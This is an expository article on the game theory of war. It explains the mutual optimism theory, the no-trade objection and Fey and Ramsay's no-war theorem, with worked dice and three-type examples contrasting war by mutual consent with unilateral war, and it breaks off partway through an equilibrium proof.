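# Unilateral war initiation and the no-trade objection to mutual optimism

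## Mutual optimism, the no-trade objection and the question of who can start a war

The mutual optimism explanation of war, a standard one in international relations, holds that states fight when each, based on its private information, expects more from war than from the peaceful alternative. An argument from economics challenges this explanation. If two rational opponents are both willing to fight, each can consider what the other must know to be willing, and doing so should make it less optimistic. The argument is called the no-trade objection because economists developed the reasoning for trade in risky assets. One reply is that an attack, unlike a sale, does not need both parties' consent. Political scientists have argued since 2007 over whether that difference answers the objection.

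### Two hopeful sides

The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the mutual optimism explanation its best-known form in *The Causes of War* (1973), where he wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength" (quoted in Fearon 1995, *Rationalist Explanations for War*). Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reconstruct how this disagreement leads to war through bargaining. A state can always try to take what it wants by force, so it will accept no less in talks than it expects to gain by fighting. If both sides expect to gain a great deal, their minimum demands may add up to more than there is to divide.

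Donald Wittman expressed the same idea in terms of probability in 1979. Each side estimates its chance of victory from different information, so the two estimates need not add up to one. The two sides need not both think they will probably win, as Fey and Ramsay (2007) note in a footnote to *Mutual Optimism and War*. If one state puts its chance of winning at 45 percent and its opponent claims 70 percent, their estimates still conflict. Wittman also used the idea to explain how wars end. He argued that fighting continues until the two estimates are close enough to allow a settlement that both sides prefer.

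Blainey attributed leaders' high hopes largely to psychology. As Fearon points out, Blainey blamed moods, patriotic fervour and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Such leaders are not a problem for the mutual optimism explanation, because a leader who is certain that his enemy cannot see the truth will learn nothing from the enemy's readiness to fight. The dispute is about a narrower version, in which both leaders are rational, each knows that the other is, and their estimates differ only because each has information that the other lacks.

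### The bargaining range

War is costly, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the war would have decided. Fearon began with the puzzle of why they don't, which any version of the mutual optimism explanation has to resolve.

Two sides, D and S, dispute a good of size 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, D wins the whole good with probability p and S wins it with probability 1 − p. War also reduces D's payoff by c_D and S's by c_S, both greater than zero. On average, war is worth p − c_D to D and 1 − p − c_S to S.

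Now let x be D's share in a peaceful division. D prefers the division to war if x is greater than p − c_D. S receives 1 − x and prefers the division if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − c_S, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + c_S. Every division that gives D a share between p − c_D and p + c_S therefore beats war for both. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is c_D + c_S, so as long as war costs anything, it contains some settlements. (The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake.)

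In Fearon's own example, two parties must split $100. Either can start a war, which costs each party $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each party, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

Optimism can close this range. Suppose each party is certain of victory. Each now values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives $80 to both. In general, write p_D for D's estimate of its own chance of winning and p_S for S's estimate of its own. No division satisfies both once

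p_D + p_S > 1 + c_D + c_S.

Mutual optimism therefore rules out a peaceful split only when the two parties' estimates of winning add up to more than one by a margin that outweighs the combined costs of war. In the $100 example, the estimates must sum to more than 1.4. If each party gives itself a 60 per cent chance, war is worth $40 to each, so both still prefer an even split. At 75 per cent, war is worth $55 to each, and no split of the $100 gives both that much.

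Fearon offers the Russo-Japanese War as a historical example of clashing estimates. In early 1904 Russia's leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two probabilities sum to nearly 1.5. Fearon traces much of the gap to private information, since Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew more about the quality of its own untested army. These estimates fit Blainey's account well, but the decision to fight fits it less well because Japan's choice alone was enough to start the war. The Tsar and his advisers did not want this war, which they saw as a costly diversion from more important theatres, and they refused concessions because they believed Japan would not dare to attack.

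### What rational opponents know

To work out what rational leaders should conclude from each other's behaviour, the literature uses a few terms from game theory.

A side's type is one possible version of that side, defined by its private information. For example, a state with a secret weapon is a strong type if the weapon works and a weak type if it failed its tests, and the opponent cannot tell which type it faces.

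The common prior is the probability distribution that both sides share before either receives private information. For instance, both might believe that weapons of this kind work half the time.

A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. For example, it is common knowledge that Britain is an island. If enemy spies discover a flaw in a weapon but its owners don't know about the discovery, the flaw is not common knowledge.

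In a Bayesian equilibrium, every type of each side does the best it can given the other side's plan and its own beliefs, which follow from the common prior by the rules of probability. "Strong types attack, weak types settle" is such an equilibrium if, given the opponent's plan, no strong type would gain by settling and no weak type would gain by attacking.

A side's naive estimate is the result it expects from war given only its own information, before it infers anything from the other side's choices. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, call a side optimistic when its naive chance of victory, minus its expected cost of war, exceeds what it expects from the settlement. If the settlement is an even split and war costs 0.05, a side is optimistic when it puts its chance of winning above 55 per cent. Optimism is mutual when both sides are optimistic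 and unilateral when exactly one is. A side that is optimistic by this definition may think differently once it has considered the other side's conduct.

### Why optimists should not bet against each other

The game theorist John Harsanyi held that two rational agents with the same information about an uncertain event should reach the same beliefs about it. The models build in this view by assuming a common prior, so rational leaders can disagree about the likely winner only if they have seen different evidence. Each leader's opinion then gives the other evidence about who would win.

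Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people with a common prior cannot, in his phrase, agree to disagree. If their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey extended this reasoning to markets, showing that rational traders with a common prior cannot trade a risky asset merely because their private information differs. This result became known as the no-trade theorem. People may still trade for other reasons, for example because one of them needs cash.

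In a simple example, a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 or nothing. A buyer and a seller each receive a separate private report on it, and each report is right three times in four. The buyer's report is good, so she values the share at $75, while the seller's is bad, so he values it at $25. Going only by their own reports, each expects to gain $25 from a trade at $50. But the buyer can infer that the seller would sell at $50 only if his report was bad. Since the two reports are equally reliable, they cancel out, and the share's expected value is $50. The seller can reason the same way about the buyer. Neither then expects to gain from the trade, so even the smallest brokerage fee would make both decline it.

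More elaborate reports do not help the traders. Whatever the buyer gains, the seller loses, and because they share a common prior, both give the same weights to the cases in which the sale goes through. Their expected gains over those cases therefore sum to zero, so they cannot both expect to come out ahead.

War between two optimists looks like a worse version of this kind of trade. One side's gain is the other's loss, and the costs of fighting replace the brokerage fee. If each side knows that the other is willing to fight, each should suspect that the other has information it lacks, and at least one of them should then prefer to settle. This suspicion is justified only if the private information is relevant to who would win. If a state's private information is only about its own tolerance for losses, the opponent learns nothing about its own chances on the battlefield from that state's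 willingness to fight.

Aumann's theorem alone does not establish the objection, because governments seldom make their estimates of victory common knowledge. Fearon concluded more modestly that leaders should distrust their own estimates, since they know the other side has information too, and that both sides could gain by pooling what they know. A rationalist explanation of war must therefore show what stops them from doing so. Fearon's answer was that each side has reasons to bluff or conceal information. Fey and Ramsay objected that earlier writers on war, including Fearon, had considered only common knowledge of estimates and neglected what the sides learn from each other's choices. If war requires both sides' consent, its outbreak reveals that both consented, even if neither announced its estimate of victory. Fey and Ramsay derived their 2007 no-war theorem from this point. Under the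 theorem, war cannot occur in equilibrium if either side can secure a settlement and the model's other assumptions hold.

### Two signatures or one

The no-trade argument depends on both parties being known to be willing. When a sale goes through, buyer and seller both know that both of them wanted it, because either could have refused. But one state can start a war alone by attacking another. The defender is then at war whether it wanted to be or not, so its being at war proves nothing about its estimate of victory.

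This simplest form of the rejoinder creates a problem for the people most inclined to use it. If one optimistic side is enough to start a war, it is no longer clear what the other side's optimism explains. Fey and Ramsay made this point in 2007, writing that if any single state can cause a war, "the concept of war by mutual optimism loses meaning". Slantchev and Tarar, their main critics, agree with that conditional statement but deny that it applies to the usual models of crisis bargaining.

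A good deal therefore depends on the rule by which war starts. Three such rules appear in the exchange.

| Rule | War happens when | Peace holds when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| War by mutual consent | both sides choose to fight | at least one side declines to fight | a duel, which either party can refuse |
| Unilateral war | at least one side chooses to fight | both sides hold back | a surprise attack across a border |
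| Offer, then acceptance or war (the ultimatum model) | one side makes an offer and the other answers it with war | the other side accepts the offer | a state offers to cede a province, and its rival takes the province or attacks |

In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay assume that war requires both sides' consent, so each side has an action that produces a settlement even if its opponent stands firm. They did not claim that every crisis works like this. They wanted a setting in which only mutual optimism could cause war, so that they could test whether it ever would. In their 2019 draft, they reverse the assumption and give each side an action that produces war whatever its opponent does.

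The ultimatum model is harder to classify. Fey and Ramsay hold that only the side answering the offer has the option to fight. Slantchev and Tarar reply that the side making the offer can prevent war by offering enough, so war in this model requires a choice by both sides. Fearon used a similar sequence in 1995, in which one state seizes territory and the other decides whether to acquiesce or go to war.

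### The papers in the exchange

The exchange began with *Mutual Optimism and War*, which Fey and Ramsay published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2007. The article cited a companion paper on unilateral war, so Fey and Ramsay had their rejoinder in mind before their critics, Slantchev and Tarar, responded in the same journal in January 2011.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered Slantchev and Tarar within months, in a draft dated 8 May that covers both unilateral war with a fixed settlement and bargaining over the terms of peace. Fey's curriculum vitae lists it among papers under review. Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, took up the material on bargaining in a draft of 19 December 2016. The material on unilateral war became the draft of 11 August 2019, which uses the same kind of two-country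 examples and gives general proofs. None of the three drafts appears to have been published in a journal, so Slantchev and Tarar apparently remain unanswered in print, and readers have to check the proofs behind Fey and Ramsay's case about unilateral war for themselves.

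## Why war cannot happen when either side can prevent it

Fey and Ramsay introduce their no-war theorem with a dice game between Alice and Bob. They compete only if both agree, so the game is a simple model of war by mutual consent.

### A bet on the higher die

Alice and Bob each roll a fair die and see only their own result. They then announce simultaneously whether they agree to a contest. If both agree, they compare dice, and the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other. If they tie, neither wins anything. Each player also pays a cost c for taking part, where 0 < c < 1/6. If either declines, nobody wins or pays anything.

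Suppose Alice has rolled a 4 and naively treats Bob's die as equally likely to show any number. She would beat three of the six numbers, lose to two and tie with one, so she expects to win 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6 before the cost. The same calculation gives 1/2 for a 5 and 5/6 for a 6, but −1/6 for a 3 and less for lower rolls. Because the cost c is below 1/6, naive Alice plays on 4, 5 or 6, and so does naive Bob.

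The two dice can fall in 36 equally likely ways. Both players hold a 4 or better in 3 × 3 = 9 of them, so naive players contest a quarter of all rolls. Over those nine rolls, each player expects to gain 1/2 − c on average. But Alice has the higher die in three of them, Bob has it in three, and they tie in three, so each player actually loses c on average.

Alice mistakenly counts on beating low rolls that Bob would never play. Her answer affects the outcome only when Bob agrees to play, so she should judge it by those cases alone. Conditioning on her choice mattering in this way eliminates the rolls she naively planned to play, one at a time.

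If Alice has a 4 and knows that Bob agrees only on 4, 5 or 6, she can at best tie, so she declines. Bob reasons the same way about his 4. Now both play only on 5 or 6. A player with a 5 then ties half the time and loses the other half, so she declines as well. But if both players agree only on a 6, every contest is a tie and each pays c for nothing. They therefore stop agreeing even on a 6, and the number of contested rolls falls from nine in 36 to none.

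The table gives Alice's average winnings from a contest, before she pays c.

| Alice's roll | Bob plays on any roll | Bob plays on 4, 5 or 6 | Bob plays on 5 or 6 | Bob plays only on 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/6 | −2/3 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 6 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

A 5 becomes a bad bet one round earlier than Fey and Ramsay say. If Bob plays on 4, 5 or 6, a 5 wins, ties and loses equally often, so Alice would bear the cost c for an even bet. The end point is the same. The cost is decisive at the last step, however small it is, because two players with 6s would have no reason to decline a contest that had no cost.

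The result holds even if the players don't start from naive play. Under any pair of plans, their winnings over the contested rolls sum to zero, as the share traders' gains do, and here both players also pay c. At least one of them therefore loses on average and would do better to decline on some roll, so no pair of plans under which Alice and Bob sometimes compete is an equilibrium.

In the version with countries, East and West each receive a private report on the quality of their troops or the reliability of their allies. A good report corresponds to a high roll, and the same inferences follow.

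### The general model

The no-war theorem applies to much more than the dice game. It starts from a finite set of states of the world, each a complete description of one possible situation, including the balance of forces, the two sides' technology and strategy, and the support each would get from allies. The common prior gives every state a probability. The dice game has 36 states, each with probability 1/36.

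A side's private information sorts the states into a partition, which is a set of groups where every state falls into exactly one group. The side knows which group contains the true state but can't tell the states within that group apart. Alice's partition has six groups, one for each number on her own die, and each group contains six states, one for each number on Bob's.

In state ω, side 1 would win a war with probability p_1(ω) and side 2 with probability p_2(ω), and the two sum to 1. A settlement would give the sides shares r_1(ω) and r_2(ω), which also sum to 1, so nothing is wasted. War would impose costs c_1(ω) and c_2(ω), both greater than zero. War is therefore worth p_i(ω) − c_i(ω) to side i, and a settlement is worth r_i(ω). A side need not know these values exactly. Its naive estimates are their averages over the states in its group, weighted by the common prior.

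The dice game fits this pattern if declining counts as an even split. The player with the higher die wins for certain, equal dice give each player a one-half chance of winning, and fighting costs c/2. This halves the original stakes and adds 1/2 to every payoff, which doesn't change either player's decision.

The settlement can vary with the state in any way. Fey and Ramsay justify this with Roger Myerson's revelation principle. The equilibrium outcome of any negotiating procedure can be written as a function of the state of the world, so the model doesn't need to specify the procedure. A fixed division, as in Wittman's account, is a special case, and the theorem holds for every such division, including those that give one side nothing or everything. Negotiating may also lower the sides' payoffs, provided that war lowers them more. The sides may choose at the same time or in turn, and they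 may randomise.

War requires both sides' consent, so each side has an action that produces a settlement even when its opponent stands firm. War is also a public event, meaning that both sides know about it whenever it happens, so it is then common knowledge.

The theorem is that no Bayesian equilibrium of any such game includes war if the sides have a common prior, each side's information forms a partition, and war is a public event.

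### The proof

The proof assumes that an equilibrium with war exists and derives a contradiction. E[p_1 | W] means the average of p_1 over the states in a set W, weighted by the common prior.

1. Suppose that there is an equilibrium in which war sometimes happens. Let W be the set of states in which it does. W contains at least one state.
2. Take any state in W. Side 1 is fighting there, although it could have chosen the settlement. Since its choice is the best available, its naive estimate of war must be at least as good as its naive estimate of the settlement: its chance of winning is no less than its expected share plus its expected cost of war. The same is true of side 2. Every war state therefore lies where both sides find war at least as good as settling.
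3. War is a public event, so in any state in W each side knows that the true state is in W. Every group that overlaps with W must then lie wholly inside it. W is made up of complete groups from side 1's partition, and also of complete groups from side 2's.
4. The inequality in step 2 holds in each of side 1's groups within W. An inequality that holds in every group also holds for the average over all of them, so E[p_1 | W] ≥ E[r_1 | W] + E[c_1 | W].
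5. The same argument for side 2 gives E[p_2 | W] ≥ E[r_2 | W] + E[c_2 | W].
6. Add the two lines. The chances of winning sum to 1 in every state, and so do the settlement shares. The result is 1 ≥ 1 + E[c_1 + c_2 | W], which is impossible because war has a positive cost in every state.

The 2007 article defines mutual optimism as each side believing that its chance of winning is greater than its share of the settlement. This definition leaves out the cost of war, but the proof compares payoffs with costs included. Fey and Ramsay use that comparison to define optimism in 2019.

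### What each assumption contributes

Step 2 depends on consent, because its inequality holds for both sides in every war state only if either side could have had the settlement instead. If side 2 could start a war alone, side 1 might find itself at war in states where it would much rather settle, and we could infer nothing about side 1's estimates. Step 4 would then fail, and only side 2's inequality would be available for step 6. The power to prevent war is also strong in this model, since side 1 can hold side 2 to a settlement that side 2 considers worse than fighting. This is Slantchev and Tarar's main objection to the model.

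Step 6 depends on the common prior, because the two sides' average chances of winning sum to 1 only if both averages use the same probabilities. Suppose instead that two leaders have no private information and each starts out 70 per cent sure of victory. If the settlement on offer is an even split and war costs each side 0.1, each values war at 0.6 and prefers it to the settlement's 0.5. Each leader already knows the other's opinion and thinks it mistaken, so neither learns anything from the other's willingness to fight.

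Steps 2 and 3 both rely on the public-event assumption. A side's naive estimate of war correctly measures what it gets by standing firm only if war follows in every state it considers possible. Fey and Ramsay defend the assumption by pointing out that wars are plainly visible. But a war that everyone can see once it begins may still have been uncertain when the sides chose. For example, Alice, holding a 6, doesn't know whether there will be a contest until she hears Bob's answer.

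The theorem holds without the public-event assumption, by the same reasoning that rules out contests between Alice and Bob. Suppose a side stands firm without knowing whether its opponent will. If the opponent backs down, the result is a settlement whichever action the side chose, so the side only has to compare war with settlement over the war states in its group. In equilibrium, war must be at least as good as settlement on average over those states, and combining all the groups again gives the inequality in step 4. Fey and Ramsay's 2019 proof about unilateral war, which has no public-event assumption, separates war states from peace states in this way. Under mutual consent, the assumption adds the connection with naive estimates, because when both sides know that war is coming, each must favour war on its own information alone.

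The settlement's terms also must not depend on who backed down. Fey and Ramsay give an example of what can happen when the terms do depend on this. Both sides know everything, each has an even chance of winning, and war costs each side c, which is less than 1/2.

| | Side 2 stands firm | Side 2 negotiates |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 stands firm | war, worth 1/2 − c to each | side 1 gets 1, side 2 gets 0 |
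| Side 1 negotiates | side 1 gets 0, side 2 gets 1 | each gets 1/2 |

If side 2 stands firm, side 1 does better by standing firm too, because 1/2 − c is more than 0. If side 2 negotiates, side 1 still does better by standing firm, because 1 is more than 1/2. Side 2 is in the same position, so war is the only equilibrium. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with no private information, so optimism cannot cause the war. Either side can prevent the fighting, but only by giving up the whole prize. Step 6 fails because the shares the two sides could secure by backing down sum to 0 instead of 1.

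The theorem can absorb a smaller penalty for backing down. Suppose that giving way to a firm opponent reduces side 1's share by d_1 and side 2's by d_2. If the proof's other assumptions hold, and these amounts are the same in every state, the last line becomes

1 ≥ 1 − (d_1 + d_2) + E[c_1 + c_2 | W].

War is still impossible as long as the penalties sum to less than the expected costs of war. The Prisoner's Dilemma fails this condition because the penalties sum to 1 and the costs to 2c, which is less than 1. The theorem therefore holds with some loss of face at the negotiating table, but the lower the costs of war, the smaller that loss must be. The model also excludes any advantage from surprise attack, since the value of war depends on the state of the world and not on the sides' actions.

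### Leaders who ignore information

A perfectly rational leader can learn from silence. Suppose the state is either a or b, and a leader receives a report whenever it is a and hears nothing whenever it is b. If he hears nothing, he should conclude that the state is b. An overworked leader may infer nothing from the silence and still think both states are possible. His information then no longer forms a partition, because state a belongs to both {a}, the set of states he considers possible when he receives the report, and {a, b}, the set he considers possible when he doesn't.

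Fey and Ramsay extend the no-war theorem to leaders like this one if their information meets two conditions. It must be nondeluded, meaning that the leader never rules out the true state. It must also be nested, meaning that any two of his groups either share no states or fit one inside the other. The overworked leader's information meets both conditions, as does that of a ruler in Fey and Ramsay's 2019 draft who would recognise imminent victory but never certain defeat.

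The proof needs only a small change, which is to use each side's largest groups within W. Because the groups are nested, the largest don't overlap, and together they make up W, so the averaging in step 4 still works. If a is the favourable state, the overworked leader is too hopeful when the state is b, but his estimate there is still no higher than the true average over a and b. If he is willing to fight on that estimate, war must be worth it on average across the two states, and that cannot be true for both sides at once.

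Neither condition can simply be dropped. Without the first, a leader may rule out the true state and be certain of winning a war that he is sure to lose. For the second, Fey and Ramsay give an example with four states, numbered 1 to 4, with probabilities 1/4, 3/8, 1/4 and 1/8. Side 1 would win a war in the even-numbered states and side 2 in the odd-numbered ones. Both sides stand firm in states 1, 2 and 3 and settle in state 4. Side 2 can't tell the first three states apart. Side 1 recognises state 2, but in state 1 it thinks the state is 1 or 2, and in state 3 it thinks the state is 2 or 3. The groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} overlap without either containing the other, so they aren't nested.

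In states 1 and 3, side 1 puts its chance of victory at 3/8 out of 5/8, or 60 per cent. Its true chance across the three war states is 3/8 out of 7/8, or about 43 per cent. It is too optimistic because it counts state 2, the one in which it wins, in both of its overlapping groups. Side 2 correctly gives itself a 57 per cent chance. With an even split and a cost of 0.05, war looks worth 0.55 to side 1 and about 0.52 to side 2, so both fight. (The article requires side 1's settlement share to be at least 4/7 + c before side 2 will fight. The correct bound is 3/7 + c, because side 2 compares 4/7 − c with its own share.)

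Leaders can therefore miss a good deal of information and the theorem will still rule out war, but only for some kinds of carelessness. It covers a leader who fails to draw conclusions from silence, though it may not cover one whose advisers have convinced him of something false. Blainey's leaders, with their moods and yes-men, often seem closer to the misled leader.

The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam showed in 2004 that war can occur when the sides start from different priors. In response, Fey and Ramsay argue that for any finite game in which the players have a common prior but process information badly, there is an equivalent game in which the players are rational but have different priors. They argue that the reverse also holds. Two games are equivalent in this sense if, after the states are relabelled, each player expects the same payoffs from the same actions.

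For example, the overworked leader acts just like a rational leader who suspects that reports sometimes get lost, and so concludes nothing when no report comes. His opponent knows that the reports always arrive. The two leaders have different priors about whether reports arrive, and private information doesn't explain the difference.

This equivalence extends the no-war theorem only to priors whose differences are sufficiently mild. To translate different priors into processing errors, Fey and Ramsay make two copies of each state, one for each side, and let each side consider only its own copies possible. When the true state is one of its opponent's copies, a side has ruled out the truth, so it is deluded and the theorem doesn't apply. Fey and Ramsay call the choice between the two approaches largely a matter of taste, but they prefer processing errors because that approach at least explains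 where the disagreement comes from.

### Consent as a test

A real crisis may involve several possible causes of war. One side may be unable to trust the other to keep an agreement, for example, or a leader may have something to gain at home. If war breaks out while both sides are also optimistic, the optimism may not have contributed to it. Fey and Ramsay assume that war requires both sides' consent to remove this ambiguity.

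When war requires mutual consent, a side that is not optimistic prefers the settlement and can prevent war. If both sides are optimistic, each appears willing to give up a settlement it could have had, so they should fight if the mutual optimism explanation is right. Optimism on both sides should therefore make the difference between war and peace in this setting, but the theorem shows that rational sides don't fight even here. In their 2011 draft, Fey and Ramsay call such settings a "thought experiment" and say they never meant them as realistic models of conflict.

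The 2007 article goes a little further and makes claims about real crises. It describes war as a mutual act, cites other work on coercive diplomacy that assumes the same, and suggests that a state can keep negotiating until war begins, by "hot line" if necessary. These claims are much harder to defend than the test, because a state facing an invasion cannot always talk the invader out of it.

The theorem establishes that private information about who would win cannot by itself make rational opponents fight when either could settle on terms that don't penalize settling. Fey and Ramsay conclude more broadly that mutual optimism is not a coherent rationalist explanation of war and that scholars should look elsewhere for the causes of war. This goes further than the proof, because optimism might still contribute to war in combination with something the theorem excludes by design, such as one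 side's inability to secure a settlement.

"Mutual Optimism and War" suggests that historians should reconsider whether German optimism explains the outbreak of the First World War. As an alternative, it cites Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, who argued for fighting before Russia grew too strong. That is a commitment problem, and it may well explain 1914 better than optimism does. But the no-war theorem gives no reason to prefer this explanation, because the theorem assumes that either side can prevent war, and Germany did not need French or Russian consent to attack.

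## What changes when either side can start a war alone

When either side can start a war alone, peace needs both sides, and each can learn from the other's acceptance of peace. Fey and Ramsay build their 2019 draft on this point. The simplest version of the rejoinder is therefore mistaken when it concludes that no-trade reasoning doesn't apply because there is no joint acceptance of war to learn from. However, acceptance of peace usually supports the opposite inference from acceptance of war. An opponent that agrees to fight is probably strong, while one that stays quiet is more likely to be one that would do badly in a war.

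### The cases in which a choice matters

Suppose side 1 must decide whether to attack without knowing what side 2 will do. If side 2 attacks, war follows whatever side 1 does, and side 1's payoff is the same either way because striking first brings no advantage in these models. Side 1's decision determines the outcome only if side 2 holds back, so side 1 should compare war with the settlement only over those cases.

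Let q be the probability that side 2 holds back, given what side 1 knows. What side 1 gains by attacking, compared with holding back, is

q × E[p_1 − c_1 − r_1 | side 2 holds back],

where the average also takes account of side 1's own private information. The probability q affects the size of the gain but not whether it is positive or negative. Even a leader who is almost sure that the enemy will attack should base his decision on the unlikely case in which it doesn't.

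A naive estimate averages over all the opponent's types, including those that would attack anyway. A leader who relies on it treats wars that would have happened without his decision as results of it. As under mutual consent, this is a mistake only if the opponent's private information is about who would win, not just about its own costs of fighting.

### Forcing a contest on the higher die

The dice game shows how much difference the rule makes. Alice and Bob play for the same stakes as before, and the cost c is still below 1/6, but now either player can force a contest. Fey and Ramsay do not work out this version, so the figures below are a new calculation.

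Naive players force a contest when they roll 4, 5 or 6, the same rolls on which they would have agreed to one. They avoid a contest only when both roll 3 or less, which happens in nine of the 36 equally likely pairs of rolls, so they have a contest in the other 27.

Suppose Alice has a 3 and knows that Bob plays naively. Her choice matters only if he stays out, which means he has a 1, 2 or 3. She beats two of those numbers and ties with the other, so forcing a contest is worth 2/3 − c. Before she considered what Bob's staying out implied, she would have expected to lose 1/6 plus the cost. She should therefore force the contest, and by the same reasoning so should Bob when he has a 3.

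Once both players force a contest on a 3 or higher, a silent player must have a 1 or a 2. Against a silent opponent, a player with a 2 then wins half the time and ties half the time, so forcing is worth 1/2 − c. Once both players also force on a 2, a silent player must have a 1. A player with a 1 can at best tie and would lose c by forcing, so she stays silent. Both players therefore force a contest on everything except a 1, and a contest takes place in 35 of the 36 possible combinations of the two dice.

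The table gives Alice's average winnings from forcing a contest when Bob would have stayed out, before she pays c.

| Alice's roll | Bob stays out on any roll | Bob stays out on 1, 2 or 3 | Bob stays out on 1 or 2 | Bob stays out only on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5/6 | −2/3 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | −1/6 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

These are the consent game's figures with the signs reversed and high rolls swapped for low ones. In that game, a 4 loses 2/3 on average to an opponent who agrees on 4, 5 or 6, while here a 3 wins 2/3 on average from an opponent who stays out on 1, 2 or 3. The cost is not reversed. It counts against a contest under both rules, which is why the consent game ends with no contests and this one still leaves one peaceful roll.

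The end point does not depend on starting from naive play. Under any pair of plans in which both players sometimes stay out, a player with a 1 stays out because she can never win. If the highest roll on which either player stays out were above 1, a player with that roll could not lose to an opponent who stays out. She would beat such opponents at least half the time, because they include everyone with a 1. Half is more than c, so she would do better to force the contest. The players can therefore stay out only on a 1, unless neither ever stays out.

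| | Both must agree to a contest | Either can force a contest |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice matters when | Bob agrees | Bob stays out |
| Bob's roll is then probably | high | low |
| Naive players choose a contest on | 4, 5 or 6 | 4, 5 or 6 |
| Contests between naive players | 9 of 36 rolls | 27 of 36 rolls |
| Players who draw the inference choose a contest on | no roll | 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 |
| Contests between them | 0 of 36 rolls | 35 of 36 rolls |
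| Average loss per player, naive | c/4 | 3c/4 |
| Average loss per player, after the inference | 0 | 35c/36 |

Because one player's winnings are the other's losses, each player's average loss is the cost multiplied by the share of rolls that lead to a contest. Good reasoning therefore reduces the players' losses when both must agree to a contest, but increases them when either can force one. Each step of that reasoning makes sense for the player who takes it, but together the steps leave both players worse off. On eight of the 35 contested rolls, both players hold a 3 or less, so naive players would not have started a contest.

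A high enough cost stops the process sooner. If a contest cost each player 0.7, naive players would force one only on a 6. The same steps would then end with each player staying out on a 1, 2 or 3, so a quarter of all pairs of rolls would end peacefully.

### When no peace survives

*The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2008) proves a stronger result for a similar game. Two players each have a private strength, which can take any value in a range. Either can force a fight, which the stronger player always wins. The winner does better than under a compromise, and the loser does worse. In equilibrium, the players always fight.

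The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that each player compromises at some strengths, and compare the highest such strength on each side. The player with the higher one would, at that strength, beat every opponent who is willing to compromise, so he should fight, which contradicts the assumption that he compromises. With a continuous range of strengths, exact ties have zero probability, so even the small chance of peace in the dice game disappears.

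The result holds even if war is unattractive on average, as when victory is only slightly better than peace and defeat is a disaster. It also holds for players who dislike risk. In Carrillo and Palfrey's game, the safe outcome requires agreement, and the players never reach that outcome. Carrillo and Palfrey contrast this with betting games, where players must agree to take the risk.

The result depends on the assumption that the stronger side always wins. One side in any pair of opponents would then gain by fighting, so every compromise hurts a side that could have refused it. Real wars are less predictable. If two armies have an even chance of winning, a costly war is worse for both than an equal division, and the other side's inaction gives neither a reason to attack. Fey and Ramsay's first example with three types shows that peace can survive between such opponents.

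### Attack, defence or neither

In this example, two countries each receive half of a disputed good unless one of them starts a war. A country's payoff from war is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, minus its own cost of war. Each country is equally likely to be type A, B or C and knows only its own type.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate the types with a new and unproven weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. Type A has gas and a reliable way to deliver it. Type B has gas masks but cannot use gas, and type C has neither gas nor masks. The table gives the probability that country 1 wins; otherwise, country 2 wins.

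| | Country 2 is A | Country 2 is B | Country 2 is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Country 1 is B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Country 1 is C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gas gives type A an overwhelming advantage over type C, but type B's masks make it the likely winner against type A. In every other pairing, the two countries have even chances.

A country's naive estimate of its chance of winning is the average across the opponent's three types. For type A this is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3 = 17/30. For type B it is (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, also 17/30, and for type C it is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3 = 11/30. Types A and B are optimistic if 17/30 − c is more than 1/2, which requires the cost c to be below 1/15. Type C is never optimistic. Fey and Ramsay assume that both countries' costs are below 1/15, so naive countries of type A or B would attack and those of type C would not.

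In equilibrium, only type A attacks. A country that holds back must therefore be type B or C, so each type should judge war by considering only those two types as possible opponents.

| Type | Naive chance of winning | Chance against a quiet opponent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17/30, about 0.57 | (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6 | attack |
| B | 17/30, about 0.57 | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 | hold back |
| C | 11/30, about 0.37 | (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5 | hold back |

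Type A gains from attacking because 0.6 − c is more than 0.5 for any cost below 0.1. Types B and C can expect only an even fight, which is worth 0.5 − c, less than half the good.

Type B is optimistic only because of its advantage over type A. But if the opponent is type A, war will happen whether or not type B attacks, and type B will have that advantage either way. Attacking therefore adds only wars against types B and C, over which it has no advantage. As in the dice game, an opponent that does not attack is weaker on average, but type B is less likely to beat it, because it cannot be type A, the one type that type B was likely to beat.

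The appendix to the 2019 draft proves that no other equilibrium exists when country 1 moves first and country 2 sees that move. The proof uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires country 2 to respond optimally to an unexpected move, given some belief about its opponent.

1. Type C never has more than an even chance against anyone. Country 2 therefore never attacks as type C, whatever it believes about country 1. Country 1 knows that such an opponent will hold back, so it does not attack as type C either.
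2. Type A can therefore count on type C being among its quiet opponents. Compared with the settlement, attacking gains it 0.4 − c against C, loses c against A and loses 0.2 + c against B. Even if all three opponents hold back, the sum is 0.2 − 3c, which is positive when c is below 1/15. Type A therefore always attacks.
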